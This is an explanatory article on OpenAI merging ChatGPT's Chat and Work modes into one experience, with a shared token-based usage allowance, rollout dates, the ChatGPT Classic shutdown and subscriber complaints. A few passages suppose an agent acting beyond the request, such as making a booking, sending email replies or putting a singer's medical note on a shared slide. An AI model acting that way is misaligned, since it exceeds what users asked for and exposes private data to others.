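Suppose the trip to Portugal has grown into a tour for a choir of thirty, and the organiser, a Pro subscriber, has to present the plan to the choir's committee. The steps below combine the email with OpenAI's October instructions for Slides, its presentation editor. Slides started from Work in October, so details may differ in the merged version.

The organiser first asks whether it would be cheaper to fly everyone to Lisbon or to Porto, and ChatGPT answers as it would have in Chat. She then attaches a recording of the last committee meeting, which paying users have been able to do with audio files since 6 October, and asks what the members were worried about. OpenAI warns that transcripts may contain errors. In this transcript, the treasurer's allowance appears as £900 a head instead of £500, and she corrects it.

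Then she asks for ten slides. With separate tabs, she would have switched to Work for this, but now she stays in the same conversation. She has ChatGPT use the conversation so far, a budget spreadsheet and, as a guide to style and layout, the deck from last year's tour. She could have given it an outline instead.

She doesn't have to watch the task run. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work*, the July launch page for Work, described starting a task on a phone, reviewing a draft while out and picking the work up again at a desk. In the desktop app, she could also ask aloud how the task is going, using the voice controls OpenAI (2026) described to Business customers.

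Suppose ChatGPT finds a hotel with enough rooms for thirty people and offers to reserve them. The user has to approve or refuse, and she would want ChatGPT to ask before making a booking that large.

When the draft arrives, the fourth slide has an old price for the coach. She can type over it or ask ChatGPT to change it, and she can edit images, shapes and charts the same way. She invites the treasurer, who edits the deck at the same time and leaves comments. She can then present the deck directly from ChatGPT, export it from the web version to PowerPoint, PDF or Google Slides, or open it from the desktop app in PowerPoint or Keynote.

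The email's other example, a website, would probably work much the same way. Since 29 September, Plus and Pro users of Sites, OpenAI's website tool, have been able to reopen a published site in a desktop browser, continue editing it in ChatGPT, review the changes and publish when ready. Choosing when to publish matters more for a website than for a slide deck, because strangers may already be reading the site.

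### How a question becomes a task

With separate tabs, users had to decide in advance whether they wanted an answer or a finished job. In the merged experience, ChatGPT has to infer this from the request. OpenAI's examples in the email are easy cases, since someone who asks for a presentation clearly wants one made. "Can you sort out the hotel?" is harder, because it could mean listing three hotels with prices or going to a booking site and filling in the form. The quoted passage leaves open how ChatGPT would handle such a request.

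OpenAI had already let its models make some smaller decisions of this kind. Intelligent UI, introduced in October, let the model choose the format of a reply, including plain text when that worked best. Success at choosing formats is only weak evidence that the model will choose well here, because an unwanted task could use up part of a paid allowance or send a message to someone who should not have received it, whereas an unwanted chart only irritates the user for a few seconds.

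Users keep at least two controls. They can still choose the model, and OpenAI says the model and the task determine how much of the allowance a request uses. They can also still choose Instant, which does not draw on the allowance. Instant is probably the closest option to the old Chat tab, although OpenAI presents the exemption as a usage rule and does not promise that Instant will never start a task.

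The remaining override is to include an instruction in the request, such as "just answer, don't book anything." Anthropic already gives Claude users similar advice for saving usage. The instruction should work most of the time, but it depends on the same model that might misread the request.

OpenAI's guidance on related features gives users much of the responsibility, such as deciding what a dot may do alone. For automations that start when something changes in a connected app, the user's account must have access to the information the task needs. OpenAI says that sharing a Page, a type of shared document introduced in September, does not expose the owner's private chats or memory, but that everyone who can view the Page can see what is on it.

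That last point also applies to the choir. If ChatGPT takes a singer's medical note from the organiser's email and puts it on a slide about travel insurance, the whole committee will see it. Permission settings may not catch this, because the organiser gave ChatGPT access to her email and asked it to make slides. She has to read the deck before she shares it.

Opening the Work tab more or less told ChatGPT that the user wanted it to act, and removing the tabs removes that signal. Someone who connected an email account months ago just to search it from Chat may not expect ChatGPT to start sending email replies from the same conversation. Approval settings therefore matter more after the merger, and users with several connected apps have good reason to check theirs before the change reaches them.

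### Old chats, projects and settings

OpenAI mostly combined Chat and Work conversations in July, when it gave the two modes a shared list and shared projects. According to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, users still choose Chat or Work when they start a new conversation inside a project. The merger should remove that choice without requiring anyone to move old material.

Settings are a harder problem because the two modes had different ones. Work had default "Power" presets, which could change without the user doing anything. When GPT-6.1 Terra arrived in October, for instance, Terra at Medium replaced GPT-6.1 Sol at Light in some Plus and Pro users' presets. A single mode presumably needs a single set of defaults, so some people's familiar requests will go to a different model or get a different amount of reasoning.

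Companies have more to sort out. The merger removes the boundary that let administrators turn Work off for some staff while leaving Chat on. In July, OpenAI could reassure organisations that its new layout didn't change their access permissions, security settings or how they paid. The December change goes further, at least for Business customers, because it also affects how OpenAI counts their usage.

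### The Pro test and the December rollout

Testing began about three weeks after the email. According to Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT ha iniziato a unire Chat e Work, nonostante i feedback*, Sottiaux wrote on X that OpenAI was starting to introduce the merged experience to a small group of Pro users to gather feedback before expanding access. *OpenAI Merges ChatGPT Chat and Work Into One Usage Meter* (Faisal, 2026) dates the start to a Tuesday, which was 24 November.

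This date is better than the one in the Spanish article on Claude and ChatGPT, which described a test with desktop users as already under way on 2 November. The next day, *OpenAI将停用旧版ChatGPT Classic应用，合并聊天和工作标签页* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 and relying on 9to5Mac, reported that OpenAI was telling users the test would begin in the coming weeks. This agrees with Sottiaux's later statement that OpenAI was only then starting.

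The testers probably got the new way of counting usage along with the new mode. By late November, OpenAI had warned on its help page that a small group might notice changes to their usage before December, and Faisal described the single interface and the shared meter as one change. If the testers did get both, OpenAI can learn whether they like the combination, but it will be harder to tell which part any complaints are about.

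Pro subscribers use ChatGPT heavily, so releasing the design to them first should expose problems quickly. But they have much larger usage allowances than Plus subscribers, who could have a very different experience of it.

OpenAI scheduled the wider release for December without naming a day. On 30 November, Faisal still described it as due in December. The table shows the rollout status for each plan at the start of December, along with the separate redesign of the phone app.

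| Plan | Merged experience | Redesigned phone app |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Not in the December announcement | Not among the plans named on 2 December |
| Plus | Due in December | Rolling out |
| Pro | Small test from 24 November, wider release due in December | Rolling out |
| Business | Due in December | Rolling out |
| Enterprise | Not in the December announcement | Not among the plans named on 2 December |

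On 1 December, OpenAI's guide to the modes still had menus for Work and Codex, with new models in them, so the old arrangement was still in use. The December announcement did not include Enterprise, probably because its administrators have separate controls. Anthropic also left its Enterprise customers until later.

It is less clear which devices will get the merged experience first. TecStudio and Webrazzi's *OpenAI, ChatGPT'nin Chat ve Work sekmelerini birleştiriyor* (2026) both described the merger as a change to the desktop app, where the two tabs are most visible. Sottiaux identified his testers by plan, and OpenAI's help page refers to the main ChatGPT experience without limiting it to one device. The web and phone versions will probably follow if they are not part of the first release, because keeping separate Chat and Work options there for long would be awkward.

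### The redesigned phone app

Many ChatGPT users saw a new phone app layout at around this time, which was separate from the merger. OpenAI began releasing it in November, with a navigation bar at the bottom of the screen and the option to pin favourite features. Sobotka (2026) reported it in *Mobilní aplikaci ChatGPT čeká výrazná změna designu* on 24 November, the same day the Pro test of the merger began.

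The following week, OpenAI extended the phone redesign to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers and added a More tab, according to KBY Technologies' *ChatGPT’s Redesigned Mobile App Reaches Plus Users*, which describes OpenAI's release notes of 2 December. A day later, Qureshi (2026) reported in *ChatGPT’s Redesigned App Lands on iPhone Duo as Dots Assistants Expand* that the redesign had reached Apple's iPhone Duo. It was unclear whether British users had the redesign, because OpenAI's notes and press reports disagreed.

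Users soon complained about the new mobile interface. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT's new mobile UI draws complaints over navigation, customization, and more*, listed cluttered chat histories, fewer ways to customise the app and trouble selecting models. The most concrete complaint was that OpenAI had removed the dedicated button for starting a new chat, an odd choice given how often people open the app just to ask a quick question.

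Justin Bleuel of OpenAI hinted that the button might return. As of 8 December the company had still made no commitment, as Keverenge reported in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (2026).

Some users also complained that they could not go back to the old layout. This seems to contradict KBY Technologies, which described a switch in Settings for turning the new design on or off. Washenko (2026) also mentioned a switch in *How to access the redesigned ChatGPT app*. Most likely, OpenAI had not given the switch to everyone, though some people may not have found it.

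The phone redesign overlaps with the merger of Chat and Work in timing and in the plans it covers, but the reports suggest it is a separate project. Washenko described the new app as built around OpenAI's personal agents, and Sobotka and Qureshi both connected it with wider access to dots. Keverenge attributed the missing button to the phone redesign itself. OpenAI could have moved the button while keeping the choice between Chat and Work, and it could put the button back after the merger.

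The new phone layout and the merged experience are both meant to bring agents closer to where people chat, and a Plus user could get them within days of each other. Someone who complains about "the new ChatGPT" in December may therefore have either one or both.

### The end of ChatGPT Classic

On 2 November, OpenAI also told people who had avoided the July app by staying with ChatGPT Classic that the older program would stop working on 30 January 2027. The notice appeared when they opened Classic and linked to the new app's download page, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT Classic 将于 2027 年 1 月底正式停服*.

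Webrazzi gave the same date, as did AppleInsider's *ChatGPT Classic app getting killed off, in favor of desktop app* (2026). The retirement applies to both Windows and Mac, according to the headline of Finance.ua's *OpenAI відмовиться від ChatGPT Classic для Windows і macOS*.

In July, OpenAI told users they could keep using Classic, saying that "no migration is required at launch". This was correct at the time, but OpenAI didn't say how long it would support the old app. The November notice set a deadline almost three months away.

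OpenAI was already falling short of its promise to keep bringing new models to Classic before then. AppleInsider noted that Classic had not received a new model for some time. 凤凰网 said Classic had hardly changed since July and was becoming less reliable, because OpenAI's newer models increasingly depended on features of the new app, such as the choice of how much reasoning to use.

OpenAI says Classic users will keep all their conversations and can continue them in the new app. This should be the easiest part of the move, since chats are tied to the user's account rather than the program. Mac users who preferred Classic because it was small and written for the Mac will still lose those advantages, and the new app's layout will change again at about the time they switch.

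Europa Press' *OpenAI retirará ChatGPT Classic en enero* (2026) covered both the retirement and the merger, which have much the same effect for Classic users. Classic never had Work, so it gave them a desktop program just for chat. After 30 January, they can use the new app, which has an agent built in, or open ChatGPT in a browser.

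## How the shared usage allowance works

Before the merger, paying subscribers had two usage allowances. Work and Codex shared one, and Chat had its own, which OpenAI counted mainly in messages. *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of someone who uses up the Codex allowance building an app and then takes the hard questions to Chat. From December, Chat, Work and Codex will share one allowance on the Plus, Pro and Business plans. OpenAI has not published its size.

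### The old limits

OpenAI did not set a fixed number of messages for Work and Codex, because the work requested in a single message could range from a spelling correction to a day's programming. Plus and Standard Business subscribers had a limit for each five-hour window and another for each week, and they could continue only if they had usage left under both. A new window started with the first message they sent after the previous one ended. Plus subscribers had only the weekly limit for several weeks in the summer, until OpenAI restored the five-hour limit on 25 August, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*.

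The limits on Chat are harder to establish, because OpenAI published fewer numbers as the year went on. In June, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* listed a limit of up to 160 messages every three hours for Plus and Go users, after which they got a smaller model. Ejaz (2026), in *ChatGPT Plus Limits 2026*, also cited OpenAI for a limit of 3,000 reasoning messages a week on Plus and Business, but the June page doesn't include that figure. By the end of October, OpenAI said only that reasoning limits depended on the plan, and that ChatGPT might continue with another model after a user reached the limit.

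OpenAI was more precise about the Pro option in Chat, at least for Business. The table combines information from OpenAI's pages on Business limits and Pro tiers with its guide to GPT-6 Astra, which still described separate allowances on 5 December.

| Plan | Pro option in Chat | Work and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Plus | Not included | Five-hour and weekly limits. Estimated messages per five hours: 5–45 with GPT-6 Astra, 15–150 with GPT-6 Sol, 350–3,000 with GPT-6 Luna |
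| Pro 100 | One weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro and the older GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, no figure | No five-hour limit, size unpublished |
| Pro 200 | Weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro and daily limits for GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, no figures | No five-hour limit, size unpublished |
| Pro 500 | Weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro, no figure | No five-hour limit, size unpublished |
| Business Standard | 15 messages a month | Same estimates as Plus |
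| Business Premium | 50 messages a week | No five-hour limit, size unpublished |

The estimates for Work and Codex cover a wide range. A Plus subscriber who gives GPT-6 Astra one of the most demanding jobs could use a fifth of the five-hour limit with a single message.

### One allowance, counted in tokens

According to OpenAI's help page, the new allowance will measure all usage except Instant in tokens, and how many a request uses will depend on the model and the task. Subscribers will see one combined balance and its reset times in the app's settings.

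OpenAI already bills some customers for Chat this way. It charges companies that pay in credits 50 credits for each GPT-6 Pro message, regardless of length. In a newer price list, in dollars, OpenAI replaced such flat charges with a price per token so that all its products would use the same method. GPT-6 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens, and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Pro costs five times as much in each category.

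Those prices make it possible to compare a question with a task. The token counts here are invented:

- **A reasoned answer in Chat.** GPT-6 Sol reads 4,000 tokens and writes 3,000, most of them reasoning. The cost is just under 4 cents.
- **A 40-step agent task.** The model reads 200,000 new tokens, rereads 1.8 million cached ones and writes 40,000. The cost is $1.16, about 30 times as much.

With GPT-6 Pro's prices and the same token counts, the answer would cost 19 cents and the task $5.80. OpenAI has not confirmed that a subscriber's allowance will shrink in proportion to these prices, but stronger models and longer tasks do use it up faster. In its Word, Excel and PowerPoint add-ins, for example, OpenAI charges 5 credits per million input tokens with GPT-5.6 Luna and 250 with the stronger GPT-6 Astra.

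The hundredth message in a conversation used no more of a message limit than the first, but it may use much more of a token limit because the model has to process the earlier conversation again. Caching reduces this extra usage. Huxiu's *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (2026), a Chinese report on the change, advised readers to open a new conversation when they change the subject.

On the Pro plans, Fast mode uses the allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate, and Ultrafast uses it at 8 times the standard rate with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. A task in Work or Codex uses up allowance even if the agent makes a mistake or doesn't finish.

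### The Instant exemption

Instant does not draw on the shared allowance, so subscribers can keep using it after the allowance runs out. It is enough for a lot of ordinary use, such as translating a paragraph or asking how long to boil an egg. But it is a weaker fallback than the old Chat allowance, which included the reasoning settings. The programmer in Keverenge's example could still ask Chat about the app, but would get a quick answer to a question that might need a reasoned one.

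The exemption is less clear for Business, where ChatGPT can automatically add reasoning to Instant replies. Under the old rules, OpenAI warned that this might use the reasoning allowance. The December rules exempt "Instant chat" without mentioning automatic reasoning. Business users who want to be safe can use the "Higher intelligence" setting to change how ChatGPT adds reasoning.

### What to do when the allowance runs out

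Subscribers who reach the limit can wait for the reset, upgrade to a larger plan, or buy credits to continue using what OpenAI calls "eligible features". Switching to a model that uses less of the allowance makes the remainder last longer, but it doesn't restore the allowance once it runs out.

The word "eligible" could matter a lot because credits may not cover reasoning in Chat. At the end of November, Pro subscribers could use credits in Codex, Work and OpenAI's add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. OpenAI didn't list reasoning in Chat, and it warned that credits did not extend usage of every ChatGPT model or feature. If OpenAI doesn't add reasoning in Chat, someone who uses up the shared allowance in Codex could buy more Codex usage but not more reasoning. That difference would be awkward to keep in the merged experience, so OpenAI will probably have to let credits cover both.

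Plus and Pro subscribers have also been able to buy an instant reset for Work and Codex, which restores both the five-hour and the weekly allowance. OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets* explains that the purchase brings the next weekly allowance forward rather than adding an extra one. For example, if a subscriber's allowance is due to reset on Saturday, and the subscriber buys a reset on Thursday and starts work at once, the new allowance arrives two days early and the next automatic reset comes the following Thursday. The December rules do not specify whether these purchases will continue.

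### What OpenAI promised about waiting

At the start of November, OpenAI wrote on its help page that it expected most users would not have to wait for a reset "more often than they do now", and did not warn that anyone might be worse off. By 25 November, it had added its notice about early testers.

On 26 November, Huxiu reported that, according to OpenAI, some heavy users might reach their limits sooner. Faisal wrote that a spokesperson had repeated to TechCrunch the reassurance about most subscribers, and that the company acknowledged an effect on a small fraction of its heaviest users. Keverenge's description of the help page on 25 November does not include this warning, so it may have come from the spokesperson rather than the page. By then, OpenAI's reassurance had been public for more than three weeks.

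Some coverage overstated OpenAI's reassurance. Keverenge wrote that OpenAI expected most users "won't hit their limits as often as they do today". OpenAI expected only that most users wouldn't hit them more often, so the frequency could stay the same. The forecast was also about most users, and many subscribers never reach a limit.

### Why most users can be unaffected while heavy users lose

Let *C* be the old limit for Chat and *W* the old limit for Work and Codex. Let *c* and *w* be the amounts a user wants from each in a week, with everything in the same unit. Under the old rules, the user could finish the week without waiting if

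c ≤ C and w ≤ W.

With one allowance of size *S*, only the total matters:

c + w ≤ S.

Suppose that C = 40 and W = 60. These limits and the three users in the table are invented.

| User | Chat use (c) | Work and Codex use (w) | Total | Old limits of 40 and 60 | S = 100 | S = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light user | 5 | 10 | 15 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Chat-only user | 38 | 0 | 38 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
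| User near both limits | 38 | 57 | 95 | Fits | Fits | 25 over |

If the shared allowance S equals the old Chat limit C plus the old agent limit W, anyone whose Chat usage c and agent usage w were within the old limits is also within the shared one, because c ≤ C and w ≤ W imply c + w ≤ C + W. Some people can also use more of one product than before. A programmer who wants 80 units of Codex and 5 of Chat would have exceeded the old agent limit of 60, but the total of 85 fits within the shared allowance of 100.

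Even then, the subscriber no longer has usage reserved for Chat. Someone absorbed in a Codex project can use up all 100 units by Wednesday and have only Instant for the rest of the week. Under the old rules, the project would have stopped at 60 units, leaving 40 for Chat.

With S = 70, the light user and the chat-only user notice no change, but the user near both limits has to give up about a quarter of the week's work. If 80 of every 100 subscribers are light users, 15 are chat-only users and 5 are near both limits, then 95 would be unaffected and OpenAI's reassurance about most users would be true.

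The statement about most users would also be true with S = 20. The 80 light users would still fit within the allowance, although it would be a fifth of the old total and the chat-only users would run out about halfway through their week. OpenAI is very unlikely to cut that deeply, but the example shows why subscribers could learn so little about the size of S from a statement about most users, and why they wanted the number.

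The later warning to heavy users is more informative. If only a small fraction of users will reach their limits sooner, S cannot be close to 20 in this example. The warning also suggests that the new allowance is smaller than the old two combined, at least for some people, because if S were at least C + W for everyone, nobody who had stayed within both old limits would run out.

Another possible explanation, besides a reduction, is that OpenAI has to convert a limit on messages into a limit on tokens. Suppose two subscribers each send 100 reasoning messages a week. The first asks short questions that use 10 units in total, while the second pastes in long contracts and uses 40. The message limit counted their messages equally, so C was effectively four times as large for the second subscriber. If OpenAI sets S by adding an average user's Chat use to the old agent allowance, the second subscriber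 can end up with less total usage than before, even though the average user does not.

*OpenAI Sets Global Reset for ChatGPT Work and Codex Usage Limits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that refreshes every five hours or every week continue alongside the shared allowance. If Plus keeps its five-hour limit, combined Chat and Work use has to fit within each five-hour window as well as within the week. A subscriber with plenty of weekly allowance left could then use up the five-hour limit on a Work task and have to wait before asking for a reasoned answer in Chat.

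The news outlet Decrypt asked OpenAI whether subscribers would keep the combined amount of the old allowances or get less for the same price. OpenAI had not replied by the time Decrypt published, according to a summary in AiSeek's *OpenAI combines Chat and Work limits for a small group* (2026). OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the allowance for each plan or stating how it compares with the old ones.

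### The increases of 29 October

On 29 October, four days before news of the merger, OpenAI raised the usage allowances on several of its expensive plans. According to its release notes, it doubled the Work and Codex allowance on Pro 100 and Pro 500 and increased the allowance on Business Premium by an unspecified amount.

On 29 September, OpenAI reopened the Pro 200 plan to new subscribers and emailed existing ones about a reduction in its usage allowance. New subscribers got the lower allowance unless they qualified to keep the old terms, according to an earlier version of OpenAI's page on the Pro tiers. A month later, OpenAI cancelled the cut. It doubled the lower allowance to match the higher one, and subscribers who already had the higher allowance kept it.

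The increases applied to Work and left Chat mostly unchanged. OpenAI kept the same weekly limits on GPT-6 Pro in Chat for Pro 100 and Pro 500, and raised only the lower of the two limits for Pro 200. It did not change the Plus allowance.

Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI fusionne ChatGPT et Work autour d'un quota commun de tokens* reported the increase alongside the shared allowance, describing the increase as extra room for people who regularly use the models for complex tasks. That description is fair for Pro 100 and Pro 500. In the invented units above, doubling W from 60 to 120 would raise the combined limits from 100 to 160. OpenAI could then set S at 130, which is less than these subscribers had in November but more than they had in September. Plus subscribers enter the merger without that increase.

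### The GPT-6.2 metering error

OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Eight days later it told Codex subscribers by email that some requests to these models had "used less of your allowance than intended", and that they might now reach their limits sooner. Subscription prices would not change. Gupta (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that OpenAI gave no figures in the email and did not say whether it would charge people for the earlier use.

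Sottiaux answered both points in a post on X. He called the error a "billing mistake", as TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* quotes him. Huxiu reported the details:

- Compared with the week before, users would reach their limits 40 percent faster with GPT-6.2 Astra and 25 percent faster with GPT-6.2 Sol.
- Both models would still make an allowance last longer than GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had. Other models were unaffected.
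- OpenAI would not recover the allowance it had failed to deduct.
- Go, Plus, Pro and Business users would get one banked reset as compensation.

If "40 percent faster" means that the allowance drains at 1.4 times the previous rate, an allowance that used to last ten hours now lasts a little over seven with Astra and eight with Sol. Before the correction, OpenAI had in effect been deducting about 29 percent less than the corrected rate for Astra and 20 percent less for Sol. For a subscriber who moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra on launch day, the allowance still went further than it had with the old model, but after a week at the lower rate the correction felt like a cut.

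The rate correction was separate from the shared allowance and could by itself push someone over a limit. If the user near both limits in the table did all 57 units of agent work with GPT-6.2 Astra at the mistaken rate, the same work would take about 80 units at the corrected rate, which is over the old limit of 60.

TechRadar confused the shared allowance with the metering correction in an article on 1 December. It described the shared allowance as already in force on Plus, Pro and Business, and reported that a Reddit user had used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes. At that point OpenAI had announced only a small test of the shared allowance with Pro subscribers, so if the user was on Plus, the metering correction is a more likely cause. It may also be that neither change was responsible, since two demanding messages to GPT-6 Astra could use more than a quarter of a Plus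 subscriber's five-hour limit.

### The resets

OpenAI compensated users for the metering error with a banked reset, which its *How resets work in Codex* defines as a free, one-time reset that the user saves and applies before it expires. The reset is most useful when the allowance has nearly run out.

OpenAI then gave paid users a second refill. Faisal reported that on 1 December Sottiaux announced a global reset of Work and Codex limits on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, due at about 4 p.m. Pacific time the next day. A global reset applies automatically and cannot be saved, so it did little for anyone whose weekly usage period had just begun. Faisal also described Work and Codex as moving to a single pool, though they already shared one.

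Business customers will find it especially hard to judge the shared allowance in its first weeks. Until 31 December, OpenAI is doubling the included usage for new Business workspaces created by the end of November. It is also charging Business seats the standard rate for Fast mode, which normally costs more, until that date. A team that has enough usage in December may therefore run short in January, even if it works the same way.

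## The dispute over usage limits and price

Some programmers valued Chat as a backup for when their Codex allowance ran out. Huxiu reported that a thread opposing the merger on Reddit's Codex forum had more than 300 comments by 26 November. One user there wrote that this backup was the main reason to keep paying, because Chat still worked with only 1 percent of the Codex allowance left.

The reserve mattered because nobody can predict very well how much an agent will use. A programmer might start a long job in the evening and find in the morning that Codex has used up the allowance and left the code half changed. The programmer then needs help working out what went wrong, but under a shared allowance only Instant is still available.

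OpenAI says most users won't wait for a reset more often, but these subscribers worry about what they can do while they wait. Someone who runs out as often as before could still be worse off if they can do less during each wait.

Some subscribers feared they would get less advanced reasoning for the same money, according to AiSeek, and they had no way to check. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) report in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI used to advertise its $100 plan as "5x more usage than Plus" and its $200 plan as 20 times more. By early October it had removed these comparisons from its pricing page and had just cut the allowance on the $200 plan, a decision it later reversed. That cut gave subscribers some reason to expect another, though they were still guessing.

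Some reactions were harsh. TechRadar quotes one in its headline, *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*, and Sunil quotes a reply to Sottiaux on X that accused OpenAI of killing "the only feature that keeps ChatGPT sort of valuable as a subscription".

Huxiu describes two other objectors. One had paid for ChatGPT for more than two years and used it up to eight hours a day, but had already bought a Google AI subscription and planned to cancel ChatGPT when the change arrived. The other, a Plus subscriber who writes novels with ChatGPT, posted on OpenAI's developer forum. The novelist was willing to pay more to keep the old chat, but would not accept a single allowance or ChatGPT automatically choosing how to handle a request.

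The novelist's offer to pay more is hard to dismiss as a demand for free computing. OpenAI has not announced a higher-priced plan that keeps the old arrangement, so upgrading would only buy a larger shared allowance. Novelists also tend to have long conversations that include earlier chapters, and these use up more of a limit counted in tokens than they did of one counted in messages.

### What the posts can show about subscribers

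Three hundred comments is few compared with the 40 million people who used Work or Codex each week in October, and some people may have written more than one. Most users do not subscribe. *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that only about 3 percent of US households paid for any company's AI for personal use in June, although sign-ups were growing.

The Codex forum also attracts heavy Codex users, who are more likely than other subscribers to reach their limits. Plus subscribers who never reach a limit have little reason to join the argument, and neither do programmers who barely use Chat and may gain from the shared allowance. When Huxiu counted the comments, OpenAI had been testing the merger with a small group for two days, so nearly everyone was objecting to what they expected to happen.

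Threats to cancel are weak evidence that subscribers will leave, because anyone can post one without following through. The subscriber who had already paid Google is more convincing, but was still waiting for the change to arrive.

The posts are good evidence that the reserve existed and that some people paid partly for it, but they don't show how many people did. OpenAI could find out by counting the subscribers who ran out of Codex usage and then used a reasoning model in Chat before the reset. It later estimated that a small fraction of its heaviest users may reach their limits sooner. That estimate presumably comes from similar data, but OpenAI has not published any.

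### Whether the merged app required a shared allowance

Peter Yang, a technology blogger, wrote on X that he was surprised so many people opposed the merger, because he thought Chat and Work should never have been separate. Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, replied that the opposition was all about tokens. Huxiu agreed with Steinberger.

Steinberger is probably right about the Codex forum. Codex keeps its own view in the app, so a programmer there can like the merged design and still resent the shared allowance. Yang's point is about the design, so it doesn't address that complaint. But Steinberger's explanation doesn't cover everyone, because the novelist also objected to automatic routing, which a larger allowance would not fix.

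OpenAI could have combined the allowances without changing the tabs. Work and Codex already shared an allowance while they had separate views, and Anthropic had a single allowance for months before it merged Claude's modes.

Keeping separate allowances after merging the tabs would have been harder, because a conversation can begin as a question and turn into a task. OpenAI would have had to decide which allowance each step used, and users would have had to guess. People could also have saved their agent allowance by phrasing tasks as questions. Work already shared an allowance with Codex, so adding Chat to it was the simplest way to track usage.

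OpenAI could in principle restore the reserve without bringing back the tabs by setting aside some reasoning for replies that don't use tools. It already exempts Instant from the shared allowance inside the same app. Restoring the reserve would cost money and give subscribers one more limit to understand.

### OpenAI's replies

Sunil reports that OpenAI's spokesperson repeated the assurance about most users and promised that the company would keep working on efficiency so that subscribers get more from their plans.

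The efficiency promise has some merit. If a new model finishes the same job with half the tokens, the same allowance covers twice as many jobs. But subscribers benefit only if OpenAI keeps the allowance the same. Megalaa and colleagues point out that AI companies can change limits silently by adjusting how much of an allowance each kind of token uses.

According to Huxiu, OpenAI's support staff also replied to the complaints, saying that the desktop app still let people choose between Chat and Work, that Codex had its own view, and that existing users could stay on ChatGPT Classic for the time being. This was true in late November, but it did little to reassure people worried about December, when the choice between Chat and Work was due to be removed. Classic also already had a shutdown date. The wording resembles OpenAI's guidance from July, so the staff may have been repeating an old answer.

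### Why agents strain a flat price

Huxiu compares an AI subscription to a gym membership, where fees from the many members who rarely come cover the few who come every day. Even the heaviest chatbot users were limited by how fast they could type and read. An agent removes that limit because it can work for hours from a one-sentence instruction, and a user can run several at once.

In June, SemiAnalysis tried to measure how much the subscriptions' usage would cost at API prices, the public per-token rates that developers pay to use a model in their own software. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports that the firm bought every subscription OpenAI and Anthropic sold. It ran long coding and agent jobs on them until it hit the weekly limits, then calculated the API price of the same usage, according to 科技刀哥's *OpenAI和Anthropic的订阅模式正在暴露出尖锐的成本压力* (2026). A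 month of maximum use would have cost about $14,000 at API prices on the $200 ChatGPT Pro plan and about $8,000 on the $200 Claude Max plan. People had generally assumed a ceiling of around $2,000, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*.

The firm also estimated how much of the ceiling subscribers could use, on average, before a plan lost money. TechSpot gives the figures for the $200 plans as 5.7 percent for OpenAI and roughly 10 percent for Anthropic. If *P* is the monthly price, *V* the API-equivalent value of maximum use, and *k* the company's cost as a fraction of API prices, the break-even share is

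u = P / (k × V).

SemiAnalysis seems to have assumed that serving a token costs a quarter of its API price, since both of its figures fit a *k* of about 0.25. Huxiu uses 30 percent, which puts the cost of a fully used ChatGPT Pro account above $4,000 a month.

If 100 subscribers each pay $200, OpenAI receives $20,000. At a *k* of 0.25, a subscriber who uses the whole June ceiling costs OpenAI $3,500, so six such subscribers would cost more than all 100 pay.

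| | 95 light users, each using 2% of the ceiling | 5 users at the ceiling | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| June ceiling | $6,650 | $17,500 | $24,150 |
| Ceiling cut by a quarter | $6,650 | $13,125 | $19,775 |

With the lower ceiling, the group goes from a loss to a small profit, and 95 people notice no change. A limit that affects only a small fraction of users can therefore still save a company a lot of money. OpenAI has not said that it introduced the shared allowance to cut costs, although Sunil links the change to pressure on AI companies' computing resources.

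An AI company that charges a flat price covers the cost of a customer's excess use, while a customer billed by usage bears the risk of high costs. Huxiu reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months as its engineers adopted Claude Code.

Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions bring in roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue and use over 40 percent of the computing that runs its models. Huxiu puts the revenue share at 20 percent for the first half of the year, citing Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. The filing is the better source for revenue. Using its figure and the 40 percent estimate, subscriptions earned a little over a third as much per unit of computing as the rest of the business. Using the 10 percent figure, they earned about a sixth as much. Subscriptions make up a larger part of OpenAI's revenue, so low revenue per unit of computing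 would affect OpenAI more.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can simply raise prices or cut limits, because cheap plans bring in customers. Megalaa and colleagues attribute the surge in Codex users partly to OpenAI's generous resets, and think the resets forced Anthropic to back away from planned cuts several times.

### How much each subscription includes

SemiAnalysis published more detailed tests on 5 October. Subscribers see only a meter that runs from 0 to 100 percent, so the researchers worked backwards from it. For each combination of plan, model and token type, they sent repeated requests that used as much of that token type and as little of the others as possible, and watched how far the meter moved.

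If 2 million output tokens moved a weekly meter by 4 percent, for instance, a full week would allow 50 million. An agent uses a mixture of token types, and most of what it reads may be cached text. Let *n* be the number of tokens of each type in a typical job, *p* the API price of each and *r* the share of the weekly allowance each uses up. The whole allowance is then worth

V = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …) / (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …).

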